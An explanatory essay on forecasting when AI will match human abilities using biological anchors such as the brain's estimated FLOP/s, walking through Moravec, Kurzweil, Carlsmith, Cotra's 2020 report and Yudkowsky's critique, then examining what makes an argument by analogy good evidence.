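# Forecasting AI by analogy with the brain, and how the two uncertainties are related

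## Why forecasters start from the brain

Brain-based forecasting of artificial intelligence estimates when machines will match human mental abilities. A forecaster measures some quantity in biology, called a biological anchor, and uses it to estimate what an AI system of similar ability will need. The anchor is most often the number of operations a human brain performs each second. The forecaster then estimates the year from a graph of how much computing a given sum of money buys over time. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the approach well known in 1988. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, produced its most elaborate version in 2020. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021).

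The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence. It proves that general intelligence is possible and has whatever general intelligence requires, so forecasters who have no design for a thinking machine can measure the brain instead. Some writers also argue that if natural selection could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. Shulman and Bostrom point out a weakness in that argument in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. Anyone who makes it must live on a planet where intelligence arose, however rarely that happens, so our existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

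Convenience is another reason forecasters focus on computation. In a 2022 summary of Cotra's report, the research group Epoch AI notes that computation is fairly easy to measure, while "data" and "algorithms" lack standard units. Epoch also gives a more substantial reason: many of the designs behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had more computing power to run them on. Yudkowsky thinks convenience is the main reason, and compares the forecasters to people who search for their keys under a streetlight because they can see better there.

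### Operations, training and running

Forecasters measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in something like scientific notation. A count in FLOP is an amount of computation, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations a machine performs per second. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, gives two machines of the time for scale. The V100, a chip that cost about $10,000, ran at roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, and the billion-dollar Fugaku supercomputer ran at about 4 × 10^17.

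Most modern AI systems are neural networks, large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a lay summary of Cotra's method, describes training as a massive amount of trial and error. For example, a network receives a photograph and outputs "dog" or "cat". The training procedure compares the output with the correct label and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the network will classify similar pictures more accurately. After perhaps a million examples, the network classifies reliably. Running it means giving the trained network a new picture.

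Training a model takes far more computation than running it once. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. At full speed, a V100 would take a ten-thousandth of a second to classify the picture and a little over a day to train the classifier. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played about five million games against itself in training.

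An adult brain at work resembles a trained AI system being run. If forecasters knew the brain's speed in FLOP/s, they could estimate how fast a computer would have to be to run an equally able program, but not what it would take to create that program. Early forecasters worked mostly with estimates of the speed needed to run a system. These estimates also matter for training, because training a system consists largely of running it over and over.

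### Estimating what a brain computes

Nobody can directly measure how many operations living tissue performs, so Moravec chose a part of the nervous system whose function was already understood, the retina, and looked at how much computing a machine needed to do the same job. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) calculates this from the optic nerve's million fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each such detection, so the whole retina corresponds to 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second.

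The estimate for the whole brain depends on how one scales up from the retina. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he first scaled by the number of neurons and got 10^13 operations per second, the figure he used in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. For his next book, *Robot*, he scaled by volume, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives 10^14. His earliest estimate, from the 1970s, compared switching operations in brains and circuits and gave 10^12.

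Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. He rated the special-purpose chips in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at about a thirtieth of a human brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The test is lenient, since a tenth or a three-hundredth might have sounded just as plausible.

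The retina also does more than detect edges and motion. It anticipates the path of a moving object and signals when an expected flash fails to arrive. Researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the firing of retinal cells, and these networks imply roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith treats these estimates as weak evidence, partly because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

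The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. He took 100 billion neurons with a thousand connections each, assumed that each connection performs 200 calculations per second, and arrived at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The figure of 200 is hard to defend. Carlsmith uses the brain's energy supply to estimate that neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second (a spike is the electrical pulse that a neuron sends). One of his sources, Lennie (2003), calculated that an average of even 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. With Carlsmith's rates and one calculation per spike, Kurzweil's method gives between 10^13 and 10^14 calculations per second, which agrees with Moravec's estimate.

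Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy is the most thorough treatment of the problem. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods.

Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which resembles Kurzweil's calculation but is more careful. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. If each receives 0.1 to one spike per second, that makes 10^13 to 10^15 events per second. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can imitate with one addition, or one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per event to account for the signal's rise and fall and for the synaptic changes that underlie learning. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He separately estimates the computation needed to work out when each neuron fires, and gets the same range.

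Carlsmith extends Moravec's functional method to the visual cortex by comparing the cortex with image classifiers. He has to guess what share of the cortex a classifier replaces and how much bigger the classifier would have to be to see as well as a person. His guesses give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, and he admits that he made up the largest correction.

Physics may set an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. This limits the FLOP/s a computer would need only if every useful step in the brain erases at least one bit and one FLOP can replace that step. Carlsmith finds both assumptions plausible but not certain. He gives little weight to his last method, which compares how fast brains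 and computers move information.

He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s, a million times as much, is required.

The range is wide because neuroscientists do not know which details of the brain matter to its performance. They cannot record all of a neuron's inputs at once, and for most circuits they do not know what task the circuit performs. Researchers have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of 2020 no simulation behaved like the worm across a wide range of conditions. A model that is too simple could miss a great deal. When Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron, they needed a network seven layers deep.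 With that much compute per neuron, a brain would require about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

Counting too much detail can instead make an estimate too high, which Carlsmith illustrates by applying the counting method to a V100 chip. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per clock cycle for each of its 20 billion transistors and get 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times its real capacity. On balance, he finds the arguments for lower estimates of the brain's computation stronger. Collecting more estimates does little to settle the question, because most published ones multiply synapses by firing rates, and an error in that method would affect them all.

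Even a perfect measurement of the brain's computation would leave the minimum requirement unknown. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one other bridge exists. Counting the bricks in the old bridge shows how many are enough, but not how few a better builder could use.

### The other anchors

Forecasters have taken other numbers from biology besides the speed of one brain. Epoch AI's summary describes several estimates of how much computation went into "training" a human being, and they differ enormously.

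| Biological quantity | Rough size | Use in forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| One brain running | 10^15 FLOP/s | Speed or size of the finished system |
| One lifetime of learning | 10^24 FLOP | Training compute |
| The human genome | About a gigabyte at most | Number of parameters |
| All of evolution | 10^41 FLOP | Training compute, including the search for a design |
| The brain's power use | 20 watts | Ceiling on operations per second |

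Cotra calculates the lifetime figure by multiplying the 32 years from birth to maturity, about a billion seconds, by 10^15 FLOP/s, which gives 10^24 FLOP. (Her estimate for a machine that learns in this way is higher, since human designs often fall short of nature's.) For evolution, she assumes that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time since the first neurons, and that their nervous systems computed on average as much as a roundworm's. The two totals differ by 17 orders of magnitude, and each is a defensible interpretation of what it took to train the brain. Forecasters also use the genome because evolution passes on a compact set of instructions, while development and experience determine the wiring of individual synapses. They have used the brain's power consumption mainly as a physical limit, and Yudkowsky uses it as an example of a comparison that nobody would use to predict when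 AI will arrive.

### From Moravec to Yudkowsky

Moravec became interested in the subject in the early 1970s, when he found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even basic vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were sufficient and that the field lacked theory. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. The disagreement over whether AI lacks hardware or knowledge has continued ever since.

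In *Mind Children*, Moravec projected that a $10,000 computer would reach 10^13 operations per second, his estimate for the human brain, by about 2020 or 2030. Yudkowsky says Moravec forecast human-level AI for around 2010, when the largest supercomputers were due to reach that speed. Yudkowsky says they reached it in 2008, but Moravec, writing in 2004, already counted several that had, including one that Virginia Tech had built from 1,100 Macintoshes for about six million dollars.

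Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger audience. In his *SingularityisNear Appendix* (2005), he rounds the brain's capacity to 10^16 calculations per second and projects that $1,000 will buy that much computing around 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains by about 2049. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he called the software part of his case more controversial than the hardware part.

Counting evolution was a response to that gap, since it included the computation needed to produce an intelligence as well as to run one. Yudkowsky recalls hearing such an estimate around 2006, from someone who put it at roughly 10^43 operations and concluded that AI was nowhere near. Cotra's 2020 report used Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computation to estimate how much computation it would take to train a system of comparable size. It combined the result with the lifetime, genome and evolution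 figures, and put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky called the report's approach the best available method for a best guess, though less trustworthy than a model of how COVID-19 spreads.

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 with a long imaginary dialogue in which he argues with each of these forecasters in turn. In his view, the arrival of AI depends on the hardware available, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware a mind requires at any given level of that knowledge. He thinks only the first can be usefully graphed. Each new forecaster had corrected the last one's choice of biological number, but he thought the mistake was using a biological number at all. He accepts that human-level AI is possible and is confident that a machine could do what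 a brain does with fewer operations, but he disputes that the brain's figures help predict when such AI will arrive. Whether he is right depends on what people can infer from facts about brains about a machine that nobody has yet built.

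## How a figure for the brain becomes a date for AI

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of 2020, and then estimates the year in which a company or government could afford that much. Only the first estimate uses biology, while the second is based on trends in prices, spending and software.

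She has in mind a single trained model that would raise the growth rate of the world economy about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%, once people ran many copies of it. Researchers would build it by a deliberately crude method, taking a neural network of the kind that existed in 2020, making it enormous, and training it by trial and error.

### Sizing the model

Cotra takes 10^15 FLOP/s as her central figure for the brain and multiplies it by ten, which gives her model 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second". A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. The unit allows a fair comparison between brains and much faster machines. Epoch AI explains that a model using a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s would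 still count as brain-sized if it also read a thousand times as fast.

The factor of ten is the overhead, the first step in converting a figure for the brain into one for AI. Cotra supports it partly with a brief survey in which Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her, compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human versions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. She thinks a brain's FLOP/s is more like the energy needed to run a technology than the cost of manufacturing it, so she uses the smaller gap.

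Cotra also compared AI systems with animals. In *Biological Anchors*, a review of her report, Scott Alexander (2022) describes her comparison of a honeybee with AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, which used about as much compute as the bee's brain and seemed about as impressive. Alexander reasonably asks what it was supposed to be impressive at, since there is no common scale for StarCraft play and a bee's abilities. The survey does not single out a factor of ten either, since ten is at the bottom of its range for running costs. Cotra allows for the model being about three orders of magnitude larger or smaller than her central figure, and that range is a better guide to what she knew than the figure itself.

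Cotra next estimates the number of parameters, because larger networks need more training data. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, the processing of one input. She expects a transformative model to need 0.1 to 10 passes per subjective second. Synapses fire about 0.1 to 2 times a second, people speak about 2.5 words a second, and human reaction times would require four to ten passes a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, the model would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She settles on 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

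Treating a synapse as a parameter is another step from biology to engineering, but the forecast depends less on it. Speech and reaction times give similar rates, and the number of operations per parameter comes from existing networks. That ratio reflects how networks are usually designed, though, and Cotra mentions some with a different ratio because they use only a small part of their parameters on each pass.

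### How much training it needs

For the anchors that start from the brain's speed, Cotra calculates training compute with one formula:

Training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the model must learn from, and H is the length of each in subjective seconds. K and α come from machine learning theory and experiments, not from biology. In a worked example she uses 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, so a network ten times as large needs about six times as many data points. An error in the brain figure therefore produces a larger error in training compute. If the brain does ten times as much computation as she thinks, the model takes ten times as much compute to run and needs about six times as much data, so training compute rises about sixtyfold.

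H, the effective horizon length, is harder to estimate. It is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. When a model predicts the next word in a text, the prediction can be scored immediately, but its handling of a customer service call might not be scored until the call ends a few minutes later. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one second to several years plausible.

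Cotra bases her case for a long horizon on evolution. A model that could transform the economy would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as a person, since nobody can put every future job or scientific problem into the training data. Standard training methods are far less efficient. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, whereas professionals need a few years. Cotra doubts that researchers can write an efficient learning procedure by hand, so she expects that training would have to produce a model with its own, more efficient way of learning, a process called meta-learning. Natural selection produced animals that learn efficiently, but it acted over whole generations, which lasted months or years. She therefore takes the length of a generation as the default horizon.

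This argument turns a fact about animal reproduction into a multiplier on the computation needed to train an AI model. Cotra calls it only a "prima facie" reason for a long horizon, and she lists several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward behaviour whose benefits come later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. Engineers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Strength in some skills can also make up for weakness in others. OpenAI's program for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes in a game that lasts about twenty, but it beat human players because its fast combat compensated for mediocre strategy.

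If a model has to learn from tasks of many different lengths, the average length depends heavily on the mix. In one simple version, a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on, from one second up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Cotra did not settle on a value for q or on this way of averaging. Karnofsky reports that the technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of her analysis, and some thought her horizons were too long.

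Cotra tries to explain why meta-learning had achieved so little by 2020, when no AI system could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumes that learning a game that quickly would take a horizon of one hour and a model with 3 billion parameters, which is between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size. Her formula gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million, and nobody would spend that much to teach a computer to learn games. Her framework is consistent with the failure, but so is the view that the methods of 2020 could not have succeeded at any price.

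### Six anchors and their weights

Three of Cotra's six anchors use the calculation above with different horizons. The genome anchor changes the number of parameters, and the other two start instead from a total amount of biological computation.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median training compute, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
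| Neural network, short horizon | Brain's FLOP/s, with data points of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's FLOP/s and the genome's size in bytes | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain's FLOP/s, with data points of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain's FLOP/s, with data points of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
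| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these | | More than the evolution anchor | 10% |

Epoch AI gives slightly different figures, including weights of 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one. Cotra was still revising the report when she released it, and she described the estimates as "very much in flux" in the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020).

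Cotra raises the lifetime anchor by three orders of magnitude, from the biological total of 10^24 FLOP to 10^27. She thinks training resembles manufacturing an object more than running it, so the larger gap from Christiano's survey applies. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, also needed about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text for its training, and babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. She calls the size of the adjustment somewhat arbitrary.

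Cotra then adjusts the lifetime anchor using evidence from the market. Training AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. If that much compute could produce transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore rules out everything below 10^23 FLOP and treats values up to 10^27 as less likely than she otherwise would. This raises the anchor's median to 10^28 FLOP, ten thousand times the biological figure it is named for.

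Cotra makes no such correction to the evolution anchor, although she believes engineers could improve on natural selection, for instance by using smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness. She leaves the median at 10^41 partly to make up for computation she had not counted, such as any inside the cells of very simple ancestors, and she admits that this is a fudge. A lower median would also have put the anchor below the long-horizon one, which seemed odd to her for a hypothesis about inefficient search.

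For the genome anchor, Cotra treats each of the genome's 750 million bytes as one parameter. Each parameter would then have to control more than ten million operations per second, far more than in any ordinary network. She doubts that researchers could design such a network soon. She finds it more plausible that the size of the genome indicates how much of an ordinary network's training must involve long tasks. But a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so by this anchor, learning video games should have cost only a little over $2 million. She counts the failure to achieve this as substantial evidence against the anchor.

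The weights are her own judgement. She treats the long-horizon anchor as the default but gives more weight to the medium horizon because the available shortcuts could plausibly cut the horizon by a factor of 100 or 1,000. She gives an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount of computation, or less, would be enough with 2020 methods, though she can see why someone might say one in three. The last 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's total computation would not be enough.

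### From training compute to a year

Cotra defines the compute requirement for a given year as the amount needed to train a transformative model with that year's architectures and algorithms, allowing researchers roughly two to five years to work out a design. The requirement therefore falls as methods improve, while the amount people can afford rises. Epoch AI summarises the three trends that she uses:

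- The price of computation halves about every two and a half years and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. She took this ceiling from earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.
- Algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

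For algorithmic progress she relied heavily on a study of image classifiers, which found a 44-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2018. At that rate, the computation needed for a given result halves in well under eighteen months, but she assumed much slower progress. Alexander's second review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), quotes her as saying she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to be the weakest of her trend estimates.

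The medium-horizon anchor, which has the most weight, illustrates the calculation. The brain's 10^15 FLOP/s becomes 10^16 for the model, and dividing by about 30 gives 3 × 10^14 parameters. With the values of K and α above, the model needs about 6 × 10^14 data points. The middle of the medium range is 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds. Multiplying 10^16 by 32,000 and by 6 × 10^14 gives 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values, and her median was lower, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP. At 2020 prices of about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, her median would cost $300,000 trillion.

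The next table starts from that median and a billion-dollar training run in 2025, and assumes that algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years. The budget for 2045 is 1% of what American GDP would be if the economy grew 3% a year.

| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | Affordable compute | Required compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 8 × 10^33 FLOP |
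| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 FLOP | 5 × 10^32 FLOP |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 10^20 | 4 × 10^31 FLOP | 3 × 10^31 FLOP |

The two lines cross just before 2045. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as Cotra thought, they cross about seven years later. The date depends more on the horizon, which is a guess about how long a training task has to be. With the same trends, the short-horizon median becomes affordable around 2035 and the long-horizon median around 2058.

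Cotra repeats the calculation across her full distributions and combines the results according to their weights. Epoch AI summarizes the result as about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability reaches 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounds to 2050 to avoid seeming too precise. Karnofsky gives the results as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The probability cannot reach 100%, because Cotra assumes that nobody will build transformative AI this century if doing so with 2020 methods would take more computation than evolution used.

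### Yudkowsky's three factors

The three factors in Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* also produce two lines that cross. The rising line is the hardware available. The falling line is the hardware people need to build a mind, which depends on how much they know about building minds and how much hardware a mind takes at each level of that knowledge. Yudkowsky argues that not knowing any one of the three factors is enough to ruin the forecast.

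He illustrates this with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every eighteen months. Even someone who knew the law was true could not work out when the Earth would be destroyed without knowing the current minimum.

Cotra's model has much the same structure. Tom Davidson, who later built on it, describes its core in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) as a three-factor model. The first factor is the available hardware, which is determined by prices and spending. The second is the halving time for algorithms, which represents growing knowledge. The third is the 2020 compute requirement, the hardware needed at one particular level of knowledge, which Cotra gets from the anchors. This requirement corresponds to the current minimum IQ in Yudkowsky's joke, and Davidson calls it the most subjective of the three factors.

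Yudkowsky thinks the brain gives us one data point, and not a very useful one, about how much computation evolution needed using methods very unlike ours. He says "biology doesn't tell us" how much computation people would need to build AI at any given level of knowledge.

In his dialogue, an imaginary representative of Open Philanthropy replies that Cotra's model already allows for growing knowledge. The representative is right, because her definition ties each year's requirement to that year's methods. In the example above, the requirement falls a thousandfold between 2020 and 2045.

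Yudkowsky answers that new knowledge does not steadily reduce the compute that a given method needs. He argues that her rate, applied to the past, implies that researchers could have matched any deep learning result of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and about fifty times as much compute. But in 2006 deeper networks did not work, and widening networks helped little. He expects whoever builds human-level AI to rely on a method that uses computation differently, so scaling down the estimate for today's method will not give the right amount of compute.

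The objection does expose a weakness in the evidence for her rate. The 44-fold gain is for a task that networks could already do in 2012, and a study of that kind cannot measure progress on tasks that older methods could not do with any amount of compute. Cotra was aware of the difference between steady improvement and breakthroughs, and she assigned some probability to the possibility that no amount of compute would have been enough in 2020. A breakthrough would make the requirement fall faster than she projected, but it would not show that her figure for 2020 was wrong.

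Yudkowsky has a separate reason to doubt the 2020 figure. He suspects that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the time, would have stopped improving a little above GPT-3's level. If so, multiplying its size, data and horizon would give the computation needed to train a system that does not work. Cotra thought such a network would probably work, because simple training methods had already produced many useful abilities and larger models might be enough to produce the rest.

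That argument is about neural networks, and it uses the brain only as a guide to how large a network needs to be. Yudkowsky rejects even this use. He holds that one thing can supply a starting estimate for another only if the two are sufficiently similar, and that people building an AI and evolution building a brain are not similar enough.

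## What makes an analogy evidence

Yudkowsky's requirement that two things be sufficiently similar is hard to apply as it stands, because any two things are similar in some way. Brains and computers, for example, both process information and get warm. Philosophers of science have tried to work out which similarities justify a conclusion, and their work helps show where he and the forecasters disagree.

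### The parts of the argument

An argument by analogy starts from a familiar case, the source, and reaches a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, so the two cases don't have to look alike. The person making the argument lists the known similarities (the "positive analogy", in John Maynard Keynes's terms) and the known differences (the "negative analogy"), and concludes that the target probably shares some further feature of the source.

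A standard example is the philosopher Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets might have inhabitants (*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). The argument from the brain has the same parts.

| | Reid's argument | The argument from the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Earth | The human brain |
| Target | Mars | A future AI system |
| Known similarities | Orbits the sun, turns on its axis, has at least one moon | Recognises images, uses language, learns by changing many connections |
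| Known differences | Mars is colder | Evolution produced one and engineers the other; neurons are far slower than transistors |
| Feature carried across | Supports life | Needs about 10^15 FLOP/s for general intelligence |

Counting the entries in such a table does not show how good the argument is. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion more probable, but the argument's strength depends mostly on which resemblances are relevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer from this that lines of equal length do too.

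Arguments by analogy also differ in how much they try to establish. Many aim only to show that an idea deserves investigation. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its colour and crooked path. Since pointed metal attracted the fluid, he thought it would probably attract lightning too, and concluded, "Let the experiment be made." If a forecaster wanted only to show that human-level AI is worth taking seriously, the analogy with the brain would be more than enough. Cotra needs the analogy to establish much more, because she turns it into a probability for each year, and people have to act on her forecast before anyone can test it.

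### Which similarities count

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for a good scientific analogy:

- The source and target must share observable properties.
- In the source, the known similarities must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries across.
- Nobody must have shown that the target lacks the source's essential properties or causal relations.

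The theory of heat illustrates the last condition. Heat moves from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid would, and for a time physicists inferred that it was a substance whose total amount never changes. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into work, so the total does change. Since conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, Hesse considered the analogy unacceptable once this was known.

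Her conditions exclude some arguments that worked. Franklin knew of no causal connection between his twelve properties and the attraction to points, but he was right about lightning. The condition about essential properties is also hard to use without knowing what the argument is for. Someone who knows that the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter can sensibly guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area, even though the third dimension seems like an essential difference between a box and a rectangle.

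The philosopher Paul Bartha replaced Hesse's conditions with two broader ones. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection within the source between the known similarities and the feature to be carried across. This connection can be a causal link, a mathematical proof, a function or a strong correlation. The second, potential for generalisation, requires some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it. For the box, a mathematician would write out the proof about rectangles and check whether any step fails in three dimensions, ignoring differences that play no part in the proof.

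Bartha's approach explains how an extra similarity can make an argument worse. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. The microbes are better evidence for life on Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, than for life there today. Mars today is more like Antarctica, but the extra similarity is the cold, which hinders life.

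John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general set of conditions will separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he argues that each analogy depends on a particular fact that covers both the source and the target, and that people should assess the analogy by investigating that fact. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, grow, and merge with it. He recognised the way sunlight on Earth reaches mountain peaks before it reaches the plains. From the distance between the points and the edge, he calculated that the highest lunar mountains were about four miles tall, which compares well with modern estimates. Norton thinks the resemblance to Earth contributed little to this inference, which was justified by the fact that straight rays of sunlight cast shadows on both bodies.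 Galileo could just as well have thought of a head turning in lamplight, with the tip of the nose lit first.

Norton's example from engineering is closer to the forecasters' problem, because engineers use it to estimate a quantity that is hard to measure from one that is easy. Gas flowing through a tube loses momentum to the walls through friction, and it also loses heat to them. Friction is easy to measure from the drop in pressure, while heat loss is much harder. The Reynolds analogy, named after the nineteenth-century engineer Osborne Reynolds, treats the two processes as having the same mechanism and sets one equal to a fixed multiple of the other:

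f / 8 = St

Here f is a measure of friction and St a measure of heat transfer. Engineers learned how far to trust this equation by measuring both sides, not by consulting a theory of analogy. They found that it is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow but fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that there is no universal rule, but objects that people often use an analogy because they do not yet know the covering fact. On his account, they commonly arrive at that fact at the end of their reasoning.

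For brain-based forecasts, the covering fact would be roughly that the computation needed for a given level of ability depends mostly on the ability and only a little on the design of the system. Nobody has established this. Norton would tell forecasters to measure it, as the engineers did, but forecasters cannot yet measure the machines they want to forecast. Bartha would say the analogy can make the fact plausible, as long as computation and intelligence are connected in biology and nothing known breaks that connection in machines.

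### One case, many cases and structured analogies

Forecasters use past cases in several ways, and the brain is easy to mistake for a stronger kind of evidence than it is.

The simplest way to forecast by analogy is to pick one similar case and expect the same result. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on a single comparison, with the British port of Milford Haven, which they considered the most comparable site. Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

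A forecaster who uses a reference class collects many similar cases and looks at how often each outcome occurred. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team designing a school curriculum, and asked everyone how long the job would take. Their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a member with long experience of such projects how comparable teams had done. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years.

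Structured analogies lie between these two methods. Both stories come from Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, who suspected that people usually find one case that supports what they already expect and then stop searching. Their procedure separates the recall of cases from the forecast:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, with a list of possible outcomes where feasible.
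2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without worrying yet about how similar they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity to the situation (from 0 to 10 in their study), and notes which of the possible outcomes best matches what happened in it.
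5. The administrator derives the forecast by a rule fixed in advance, for instance by taking the outcome of the analogy with the highest rating.

Green and Armstrong tried this on eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts that had already happened and dropped the answers of experts who recognised them. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes. Some experts chose the outcome they expected, while others followed the procedure.

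| Source of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts with no method | 32% |
| Experts' own choice after listing analogies | 42% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with one analogy | 38% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. The rule also did better than the experts' own reading of their analogies. In the 22 cases where an expert's forecast contradicted those analogies, the expert was right 25% of the time and the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Years of experience in conflict management did not help.

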